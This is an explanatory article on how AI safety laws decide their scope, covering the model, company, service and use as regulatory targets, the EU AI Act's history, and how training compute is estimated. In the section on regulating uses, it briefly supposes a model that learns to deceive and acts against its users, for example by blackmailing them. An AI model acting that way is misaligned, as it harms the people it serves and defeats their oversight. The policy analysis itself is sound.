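# How AI safety rules decide what they cover, from ChatGPT to enterprise tools

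## The model, the product and the business tool built on it

AI safety rules are laws and regulations that place duties on companies that build or use artificial intelligence, to prevent serious harm. The European Union, California and New York have each adopted such rules for the developers of the most capable models. The duties include technical documentation, incident reports, risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way. Before any of these duties can apply, legislators have to decide which models, companies, services and uses the law covers.

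Different AI products often run on the same model. One model can write bedtime stories in a chatbot, rank job applicants for a recruiter and sort invoices in an accounts department. A legislator who wants to cover only one of these uses can easily write a rule that covers all three, or none.

The usual name for such software is general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI that can perform a variety of tasks, unlike narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess. The report also distinguishes models from systems. A model is the program that turns an input into an output. A system joins one or more models to other parts, such as a chat window, so that people can use them. The report gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system.

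### One model, four layers

GPT-6 Astra is a model from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Its latest version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the vendors' own announcements. OpenAI offers Astra inside ChatGPT and also rents it to other firms, one of which might use it to sort invoices. OpenAI controls three of the four layers, with different powers at each:

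| Layer | Who controls it | What they can test | What they can change | What they can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | OpenAI | The bare model | The model itself, by further training | The model, wherever OpenAI runs it |
| Programming interface | OpenAI | Requests and modifications that pass through it | Prices, limits, terms of use | One customer's access |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | The whole product | Choice of models, filters, tools | One model in the chatbot, or the chatbot |
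| Invoice tool | An outside software firm | Accuracy on real invoices | Instructions, connections, choice of model | The tool |

Training is how a model learns from data. The developer's computers run billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts connect. The longest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Later stages refine the model. One is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller set of data to adapt it, for instance to radiological images. After that, anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model on new inputs, which engineers call inference.

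OpenAI does not publish Astra's weights, so nobody else can retrain the model or examine its internals without OpenAI's permission. But even OpenAI has trouble testing for uses that its customers have not yet invented. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, attribute this difficulty to the lack of a set task. If a model has one job, such as predicting who will repay a loan, its developer can hold back some cases with known outcomes and count how many the model gets right. A general-purpose model has no single task to test this way, so testers rely on sets of questions that often differ greatly from the work people give it.

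Other firms reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests over the internet and receive answers. The model stays on machines that OpenAI has chosen. Customers pay by the token, a fragment of a word. TecAdmin lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a 2,000-token invoice with a 200-token answer would cost about 2.4 cents.

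A developer can supervise its customers through its API because every request passes through it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) sets out options for requiring this by law. The developer would have to watch for prohibited modifications, such as fine-tuning on data about chemical or biological weapons, and report any customer that makes them to the regulator, revoke the customer's access, or both.

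Developers can already cut off a customer by contract. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX, which had bought the coding tool Cursor, that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it doubted the new owner would keep to its terms of service. It let the date pass without cutting Cursor off, and on 2 December announced a new agreement with stronger protections, as reported in The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (Grok Build is Cursor's new name). A cut-off would not have stopped the tool, because Cursor also offers models from other developers, and its co-founder said OpenAI served five per cent of its customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

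OpenAI controls both the ChatGPT product and the several models in it. The model a person uses depends on their plan and their workplace's settings, so two ChatGPT users may be using different models. The product also includes web access, links to other applications and filters for harmful content. These additions can make a model safer, and they can also extend what it does. Sexton points out that OpenAI's Codex, which lets a model operate a computer, is not itself a frontier model, and he expects that rules written for models will not cover it.

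A model can be removed from one product and remain available in others. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026), the announcement published two weeks earlier, left the API unchanged, so outside firms could go on using GPT-4o. Members of the public could therefore still encounter it in another company's product.

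Suppose a small software firm sells the invoice tool. The firm writes the instructions that go to Astra with each invoice, connects the tool to its clients' accounts, and decides whether a payment can go out without a person's approval. It can test the tool thoroughly on a few thousand old invoices that a client has already sorted by hand, but it can't test Astra in the same way. OpenAI knows the model but doesn't know the job the firm uses it for. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) works through a case in which a firm in this position has to explain each of its predictions. Because the firm can't probe the rented model as it would its own, it has to build its explanation on those of its suppliers, and the explanation can become less and less accurate along the way.

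The law has names for some of these parties. A developer, which the EU AI Act calls a "provider", trains a model and makes it available. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work without having built the model, as does the client whose invoices need sorting. The software firm in the middle doesn't fit neatly into either category, and Bengio and colleagues call such a firm a downstream developer. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) described the boundary between developer and deployer as "the billion-dollar question in AI governance". A company can cross that boundary unintentionally. Wang and colleagues note that under the EU AI Act, a deployer becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose.

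Wang and colleagues argue that the original developer of a general-purpose model should not be exempt from responsibility for its final uses, even though the developer is far removed from them. They accept that many of these uses are as hard to foresee as crimes arranged by phone, for which courts do not hold telephone makers liable. But a handful of developers supply nearly everyone else, and unlike a telephone maker, they keep control of what they have released.

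### Copies that escape the developer's control

That last argument holds for a rented model but is much weaker for an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download. Downloaders run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot watch them, and they can remove its safeguards more easily than through an API. Bengio and colleagues add that nobody can recall such a model after release. While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that the choice between API and open release determines how much control each party has over the model.

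Distillation weakens control even where the weights stay secret. A smaller "student" model is trained on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and gains much of its ability. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Because the method needs a teacher, it cannot by itself push the best models further, but it does spread their abilities to other models. Engadget reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, admitted under cross-examination in 2026 that his AI company xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's outputs. That history probably explains why the December agreement over Grok Build restricts the use of OpenAI's outputs as well as its models.

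### What "frontier" and "enterprise" mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The models that qualify change quickly. In May 2026 Sexton counted seven, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. By the end of November all three companies had released stronger models. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one widely cited index, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported, "The frontier changed hands again this week."

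A model keeps its abilities when newer models surpass it. If GPT-5.5 could help somebody attack a computer network in May, it could still do so in December. A model's rank is therefore an awkward basis for laws meant to limit danger, and several laws instead define "frontier" by a fixed amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

An enterprise tool is AI software that an organisation buys or builds for its own work. "Enterprise" is a sales term that describes the customer, not how much harm the software could do. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Enterprise as a subscription plan that adds security and privacy to much the same chat models and tools that other subscribers use.

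Some business customers get a riskier version of a model than the general public does. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is the general release. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic supplies it only to verified organisations and, through a security product, to its enterprise customers. OpenAI likewise keeps GPT-6 Cyber for approved security firms. PYMNTS reports that in testing it found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Vetting buyers may well make these sales safe enough, but the safety then comes from the vetting rather than from selling to businesses. A law that exempted all "enterprise AI" would exempt Mythos along with tools that sort invoices.

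### Six test cases

Six products, most of them close relatives, make it possible to compare one law's coverage with another's.

1. A public chatbot on a frontier model, such as ChatGPT with Astra. One company builds the model and runs the service, and members of the public can ask it about almost anything.
2. A business subscription to the same chatbot. The users are now the staff of one organisation, under that organisation's settings.
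3. An invoice-sorting tool that calls the model through the API. A small firm sells it, and its clients' accounts departments use it.
4. A tool that ranks job applicants and calls the same model. Its code may differ from the invoice sorter's in little more than the instructions and the documents it handles, but its mistakes can cost people work.
5. An open-weight model that a bank has fine-tuned on its own records and runs on its own machines. The original developer may not know that this version exists.
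6. A small model specialised in biology. Models in this field include AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, which predict the structure of biological molecules. Even the category is open to argument: Bengio and colleagues count such models as general-purpose because researchers can adapt them to many tasks, although all of those tasks lie within one science.

### Two kinds of error

Wherever a legislator draws a line through this list, the rule can be what lawyers call over-inclusive, covering something harmless, or under-inclusive, missing something dangerous. One rule can easily be both. Wang and colleagues give the example of a threshold in training compute, which could cover a harmless climate model that needs a great deal of computing but miss a misinformation bot that needs little.

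Moving the line usually reduces one error but increases the other. A law that covered every product that calls a frontier model would catch the applicant-ranking tool, but it would burden the invoice firm with the same paperwork. A law that covered only the largest models would spare the invoice firm but miss the small biology model, even if that model could help design dangerous molecules. To reduce both errors, legislators need a measure that tracks the danger more closely, and such measures tend to be harder to check. Wang and colleagues add that the problem mainly affects fixed rules, such as a number in a statute. A looser standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, can be adapted to each case, but firms then have less certainty about what it requires.

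Companies also adjust to what a rule covers once it is in place. Wang and colleagues cite the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce crops with the same commercial traits. These crops fell outside the law, though they may carry comparable or greater risks to food safety and the environment.

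## Choosing what a rule attaches to

Legislators have mostly considered attaching AI rules to four things: the model, the company that develops it, the service offered to the public, and the way someone uses it. They could also start further up the supply chain. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) divide the industry into seven stages, beginning with chip makers and cloud providers. They argue that a law works better the more precisely its drafters identify the harm and the party best placed to prevent it.

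| Rule attaches to | Harms it reaches best | When it can take effect | Evidence the regulator needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and flaws that pass into every product using the model | Before training or before release | Computing records, test results | Harm that depends on the setting |
| Company | Weak security, sabotage by staff, risky internal use | Before any particular model exists | Accounts, spending plans, internal procedures | Dangerous models from small developers |
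| Service | Harm to the people who use it, such as children | At launch and afterwards | Complaints, incident reports, user numbers | The same model in other products |
| Use | Wrong or unfair decisions in a particular field | When an organisation starts using the tool | Error rates in real cases | Uses that nobody listed, and flaws that users can't see |

Waiting gives a regulator better evidence. Before training starts, the regulator can examine only a plan and a budget. Once a recruiter is using an applicant-ranking tool, the regulator can count the people the tool has rejected, but it is too late to prevent those rejections.

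Rules that apply to models are well suited to addressing flaws that spread. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that if a model has a security hole, the applications that rely on it can inherit the hole. But nobody has settled how safe a model must be, and a developer can tune a model to pass the required tests without making it any safer.

Curl and Rozenshtein put chatbots and hiring tools at the same stage of the chain, but rules on services and rules on uses address different problems. A chatbot service can harm the people who talk to it, whatever they use it for. The parents of a sixteen-year-old have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. A rule on services can require parental consent and reminders to take a break, which OpenAI could introduce without changing the model. A rule on uses applies to the decision a tool helps make. Illinois has a law against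 discriminatory AI in hiring. Such a law covers a tool that ranks job applicants but not one that sorts invoices. Regulators can set a maximum error rate for the ranking tool and check it against real cases, and agencies that already regulate hiring or medicine have the staff to do this kind of work. Some products don't fit clearly under one agency, such as a health chatbot that also answers questions about insurance.

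### How the EU AI Act came to cover models

The European Commission at first based an AI system's obligations only on its intended purpose. Under its April 2021 proposal, software for screening job applicants would have faced strict obligations but a spam filter would not, as Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. This approach works well for a tool with one job. The Future of Life Institute (2022), a non-profit that works on the risks of new technology, used image recognition to illustrate where it runs into trouble. One system looks for signs of skin cancer and another looks for potholes. A single system that can do both has two quite different purposes, so it is not obvious how a law that sorts by purpose should classify it.

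In the popular account, ChatGPT's release in November 2022 surprised the negotiators and forced them to add rules for models. Uuk calls this account incomplete, saying that the Future of Life Institute and others had pointed out the gap in a public consultation in August 2021. He is a member of the institute and is defending its record, so his claim needs checking.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) supports Uuk on the date. It is dated 4 August, two days before the consultation closed with 304 responses, by the count of the legal news site JD Supra. Its content supports Uuk less firmly. According to *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, an online reading note, the institute complained of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, an early general-purpose model from OpenAI. That complaint does not amount to an argument that the law's categories have no room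 for such a model.

EU governments were already discussing how to regulate general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired their negotiations, suggested treating it separately. By June 2022 a compromise text had an article on the subject, which Shrishak and Uuk (2022) criticised as inadequate in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof unless it regulates general purpose AI*. ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, also argued that leaving these systems out could stifle innovation, as the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) reported in May 2022.

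ChatGPT probably did affect what followed. Around the time of its launch, EU governments agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some obligations. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed a separate, tiered set of rules for the models themselves. The final agreement, in December 2023, gave all general-purpose models some basic duties, with lighter ones for open-source models and stricter ones for models with systemic risk. Uuk himself credits ChatGPT with the political urgency behind these last steps. So the popular story is wrong about who noticed the gap and when, but may well be right about why the EU filled it so thoroughly. The EU kept its rules for uses alongside the new ones, and the two fit together awkwardly. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023), written during the final talks, compared the job to putting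 a square peg into a round hole.

### The argument for regulating uses only

Some investors and engineers don't want legislators to regulate AI models themselves. Perault (2025) makes this argument in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, an American investment firm that backs technology startups and so has money at stake.

Perault points out that historically no single law has governed how engineers build computers, and American legislators put no duties on the protocols behind websites and email. If somebody attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't prescribe how to make hammers. He adds that laws against fraud and discrimination already apply whether or not the offender used AI. He also argues that rules on models would leave consumers with fewer developers to choose from, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers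 to compliance and a startup can't. He concludes that governments should enforce the laws they have and aim any new ones at proven harms.

Jeremy Howard, a technologist whom Willison (2024) quotes, also wants developers to be free to build models, but he asks for more regulation of uses than Perault does. He wants governments to write rules for AI in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

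Some laws regulate a technology itself, not just how people use it. American drug law, for example, attaches its requirements to each product, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Regulating only use makes more sense for a hammer than for software that can act without anyone directing each step. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that if a model picks up a tendency to deceive during training, its users will seldom be able to detect it and may be its victims. Rules for users make little sense when the system is acting against them, for example by blackmailing them.

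Another problem is the number of uses a rule would have to list. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose testimony is on openparliament.ca, said that nobody could count the uses of a system like ChatGPT and compared regulating them one at a time to a losing game of whac-a-mole. This objection doesn't defeat Perault's position, because a law against fraud doesn't have to list the ways to commit it. But such a law mostly applies after the harm is done. Curl and Rozenshtein note that liability deters less when the damage is larger than the defendant could pay for, and frontier laws are meant to prevent damage on that scale.

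Supporters of use rules can answer that people who test a model before release don't know enough either. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) asks how anyone could certify what a system will do with a tool that doesn't exist yet. This is a good objection to a single test before release, but it favours continuous monitoring, which a regulator could apply to a model or a company as well as a use.

Rules on uses aren't always lighter. In 2025, Texas legislators considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. Their example is a small business, which they say the bill would have exempted, but the same reasoning applies to a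 larger employer.

### The argument for regulating models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is an early and detailed argument for rules on models. Its two dozen contributors came from universities and think tanks, as well as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that such rules would cover.

Anderljung and colleagues rely on three premises. Dangerous abilities can appear in a new model unexpectedly, and its developer may not notice them. Once many people use the model, the developer can't reliably prevent misuse. And models spread fast, which lets people get around the safeguards. If all three are true, a rule that applies only after a harmful use comes too late. They therefore want developers to assess the risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, and keep monitoring it afterwards. They also discuss requiring a licence.

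Nobody knows in advance which model will prove dangerous, so the definition proposed by Anderljung and colleagues covers models that *could* have dangerous abilities. They suggest starting with models trained on a very large amount of compute, but admit that the definition isn't precise enough for a statute. It leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones. Researchers had already used a drug-discovery system to search for poisons, and it generated more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would cover a system like that with separate, targeted laws. The small biology model among the test cases could easily fall outside their scheme.

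Ball and Ramakrishnan object that much of the danger lies outside the model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method from a careless developer, or an employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems. They also imagine a company with two models, a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass an inspection, but the two could still be dangerous together.

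Another objection to using compute as the measure is that a model can be highly capable without using much of it in training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by doing more computation after a question arrives. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. o1-mini would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047, a Californian bill with a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which the governor vetoed that same month. A legislator could drop compute and attach the rule directly to dangerous abilities. But a developer would then come under the rule only if it looked for such abilities and found them, so it could avoid regulation by not looking.

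The reply is that compute only has to pick out models for inspection. Anderljung and colleagues expected regulators to refine the scope with other features, such as data quality and better algorithms. Those refinements would address the case of o1-mini if regulators made them, but not the cases of the thief or the saboteur.

### The argument for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach the rule to the developer as a whole. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers, because a widely used system needs constant monitoring against new attacks. A pill doesn't usually become riskier because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. The comparison with banks suits ChatGPT better than it suits an open-weight model, which its developer can't monitor.

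Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on broadly capable models counts towards the total. A covered company might have to report regularly on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in the models it trains, stores or runs, and disclose risky decisions between those reports. Nobody would need to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one, which is a constant problem for rules that attach to models. The clause would not cover startups or the firm that sells the invoice tool.

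A developer might try to avoid a spending test by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know this trick from banking and labour law, and that it would be easy to spot with only five to ten American firms at the frontier. They have more trouble with the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models, in which case small developers would pose part of the risk and a spending test would miss them. They reply that the leading firms would still need watching, but admit they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everyone else. Ball wrote this before he joined the White House's science and technology office.

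The American executive branch has since been considering a version of company regulation, according to a 2026 article in Lawfare. All frontier developers would come under a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would have the force of law. A company could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. Critics say the industry would capture such a body, and the article responds that the body's governance should be designed carefully.

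### The California Report's four thresholds

Once legislators have chosen what a rule attaches to, they need a threshold to separate the cases it covers from the rest. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics for advice on AI policy. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), sorts possible thresholds into four types and gives a precedent from another field for each.

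| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Precedent | When the value is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US firms with at most 10 employees need not keep certain injury records | Before training |
| The cost | Computing used in training | US factories need a permit above 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Before training, as an estimate |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Lead limit of 100 parts per million in children's products | After training |
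| The impact | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

What a law can demand depends on when developers learn that it covers them. A developer can't follow a rule about training data if it only learns after release that the rule applied. Bommasani and colleagues also ask whether people agree on how to measure the quantity a rule attaches to, and whether an outsider can check it. They cite an AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them. As a result, many did nothing.

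They mainly recommend starting from the purpose of the law. A legislator who wants to protect startups could exempt firms by head count or revenue. One who fears misuse should look at test results, and one who fears large-scale disruption should look at impact. They advise against using ordinary measures of company size for frontier AI, because these could miss DeepSeek, a small but influential Chinese company, and cover a huge firm in another industry that is only trying AI out. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test avoids the second problem because it counts only spending on AI, but it could still miss a company like DeepSeek.

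Bommasani and colleagues say that training compute should never be the only test, and works best as a first filter because it is easy to apply. They prefer test results and observed impact in principle, but experts don't agree on which tests to trust, and the developer of an open model may not know who uses it. They therefore want legislators to provide a way to change both the threshold and what it measures.

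### Requiring every test or any one of them

A legislator can combine these options, as the EU AI Act does with separate duties for general-purpose models and high-risk uses. A single rule can also be triggered by one kind of thing and impose duties on another. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a law that would apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, but would regulate the company's security, staff vetting and governance. That law would address the saboteur but still miss a company whose models were all as small as o1-mini.

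A rule with several tests can require all of them (conjunctive, in legal terms) or any one of them (disjunctive). Suppose the tests are training a model with more than 10^26 operations and spending $1 billion a year on AI. A small laboratory that spends $300 million and trains one model above the compute threshold meets only the first test. A large company that spends $2 billion on many models below that threshold meets only the second. A disjunctive rule would cover both developers, while a conjunctive rule would cover neither.

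Adding a test to a rule narrows its coverage if a model must pass every test, and widens it if passing any one is enough. California's legislators amended SB 1047 so that a model had to have cost at least $100 million in computing to train, in addition to passing the threshold of 10^26 operations. Critics had warned that ordinary models would pass that threshold as computing became cheaper, and the cost requirement kept cheap models out. If the bill had covered models that passed either test, the amendment would have added models instead.

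A conjunctive rule is also easier for a company to avoid than a disjunctive one, because the company only has to stay below one of the thresholds, whichever is easiest, instead of all of them.

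## Measuring training compute and setting the number

Legislators who regulate AI models need a quantity they can write into a statute, and most have chosen training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends this choice mainly on practical grounds. A developer that needs tens of thousands of chips has to plan and pay for them in advance, so it can estimate the compute before training starts, and a regulator can require strong security from the first day. A cloud provider can measure how much compute a customer uses without seeing the customer's model or data. A developer could adjust a model to score badly on a particular test, but unless its methods change, it can't cut the compute without weakening the model.

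Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run of 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) costs about $7 million, and one of 10^26, ten times as many, about $70 million. They assume that an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, rents for $1.80 an hour, which they admit is optimistic, and they leave out salaries and experiments. University departments and most small firms can't afford such runs, so a high threshold excludes them without a separate exemption.

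Compute is more loosely connected with danger. As developers use more of it, a model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular pattern that researchers call a scaling law. Better prediction usually brings new abilities, but these can appear abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions could barely do arithmetic before performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. The harm an ability does also depends on who uses it and how well other people can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only "a very crude proxy for risk".

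Training compute is a better guide to a model's average performance than to any one skill. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre that Heim also worked on, cites the example of a small model. Extra training that added only about 2 per cent to the model's compute raised its score on a standard mathematics test from 45 to 68 per cent.

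Like Bommasani and colleagues, Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve only as a first filter. They would require a developer whose model exceeds the threshold to notify the authorities, test the model and assess its risks. The results would determine which safeguards the model needs, and a developer whose model proves harmless could drop the precautions. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute at all, since a hiring tool can discriminate whatever the size of the model behind it.

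If a filter of this kind catches a harmless model, the tests can clear it. But the developer of a dangerous model that the filter misses never has to run the tests, so they can't correct the mistake.

### Estimating compute from the model or from the chips

A developer can work out training compute from the size of the model or from the hardware it used. The first method needs the number of parameters, another name for the weights, and the number of tokens the model learns from:

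*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10^22 operations, about 450 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B.

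The second method multiplies the speed of the machines by the time they ran:

*training compute ≈ chips × operations per second × share of peak speed × seconds*

Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second at its peak, but averages 40 per cent of that because it spends time waiting for data and other chips. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

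People often confuse this total with the speed of the hardware. *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, defines training compute as a number of operations "per second", which is how engineers rate a chip. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100, an older Nvidia chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A developer would need to run about 53,000 of these chips for a week at that speed to reach 10^25 operations.

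Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They want developers to report both figures and regulators to use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which favours neither method.

The European Commission (2025) covers both methods in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. Developers can choose either one as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The choice makes no difference for a model at 4 × 10^25, but it could decide a close case. If one method gives 8.5 × 10^24 and the other 1.2 × 10^25, the developer can report the figure below the threshold. Erben and colleagues are fairly relaxed about errors of this size because the thresholds in use are a factor of ten apart.

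### What goes into the total

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the field has no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the longest stage, but the EU AI Act uses a cumulative figure. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities to include.

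Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should count only the compute used in pre-training. Researchers had established scaling laws for that stage only, and fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest addition they knew of was about 14 per cent. Firms also fine-tune the same model again and again, and would have to recalculate the total each time if fine-tuning counted.

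A year later, Heim and colleagues recommended in the Commission study that all compute that directly changes the released model's weights be counted by default. In the meantime, DeepSeek had spent about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on the later stages of training to improve its reasoning. Erben and colleagues say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. Legislators who had written the 2024 advice into a statute would already have needed to amend it.

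**Failed runs.** Developers abandon some training runs and start again. Under the rule Erben and colleagues propose, an abandoned run shouldn't count toward training compute, because none of its weights end up in the released model. If the developer resumes from a saved copy after a crash, the compute used to produce that copy should count. An estimate based on hardware use can easily include the failures by accident, since the chips were running either way.

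Developers often use one model to generate training material, called synthetic data, for another. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to produce material that could be reused elsewhere, such as a set of questions with graded answers, but count the compute used to produce data for one model at one point in its training. Recital 111 lists "synthetic data generation" without making this distinction. A developer that generates a large reusable dataset could get quite different totals under the recital and the proposal.

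In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Producing the attempts can take far more computing than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to work out each move and only 10^11 to learn from it, so leaving out the play would shrink its total by a factor of more than 500. Erben and colleagues would count the play, because the moves depended on what the program could do at that moment. The formula based on model size can leave out this computing entirely if the developer enters only the tokens used for learning.

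**Mixture-of-experts models** contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Because the other parameters do no work on that token, engineers put only the 40 billion into the formula and get 3.6 × 10^24. Putting in all 600 billion would give 5.4 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model well above the EU's threshold.

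Under a separate Commission rule, a distilled model's training compute includes the compute used to train the larger model it was distilled from (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

### Who checks the developer's figure

At first, nobody checks a provider's estimate of its training compute. Under the EU AI Act, the provider itself sends the estimate to the Commission, sometimes before training has finished, according to the law firm Freshfields. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare the estimate based on hardware with the one based on model size and look into any large gap. Regulators could also investigate a model that performs unusually well for its declared compute, and protect employees who report false figures.

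Cloud providers hold better evidence, because they record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. But Erben and colleagues say it's unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators the power to demand those records. Finding a training run that a developer never declared would be harder still. Erben and colleagues suggest making cloud providers identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and keeping a register of large computing clusters. Both would probably need new laws or international agreements.

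Outsiders have much less information, and have to estimate compute when developers don't disclose it. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, publishes such estimates in its database of AI models. It labels an estimate "confident" if it is likely to be within a factor of 3 of the true figure, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. When Epoch inferred compute from test scores for models whose compute it already knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Estimates this accurate can expose a developer that declares a tenth of its real compute, but they can't settle whether a model close to the threshold is above it.

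### Where the numbers came from

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It was the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Companies using more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to tell the federal government, describe how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

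Heim and Koessler say the order was meant to cover future models. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported reaching 10^26 operations. The order also required the Secretary of Commerce to keep the technical conditions up to date. President Trump revoked the order after returning to office in 2025, but by then California's legislators had used the same number in SB 1047, and others have adopted that number since.

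EU negotiators set the threshold at 10^25 operations in the agreement they reached in December 2023. Erben and colleagues think the negotiators probably wanted to cover the most advanced models of the day. The timing supports this, since Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, then its leading model, and only four models in Epoch's data had passed 10^25 by the end of 2023. The EU threshold therefore covered models already on the market, while the US threshold would apply only to the next generation. Heim and Koessler stress how uncertain researchers are about the risk at any given level of compute, so neither figure marks a known point of danger.

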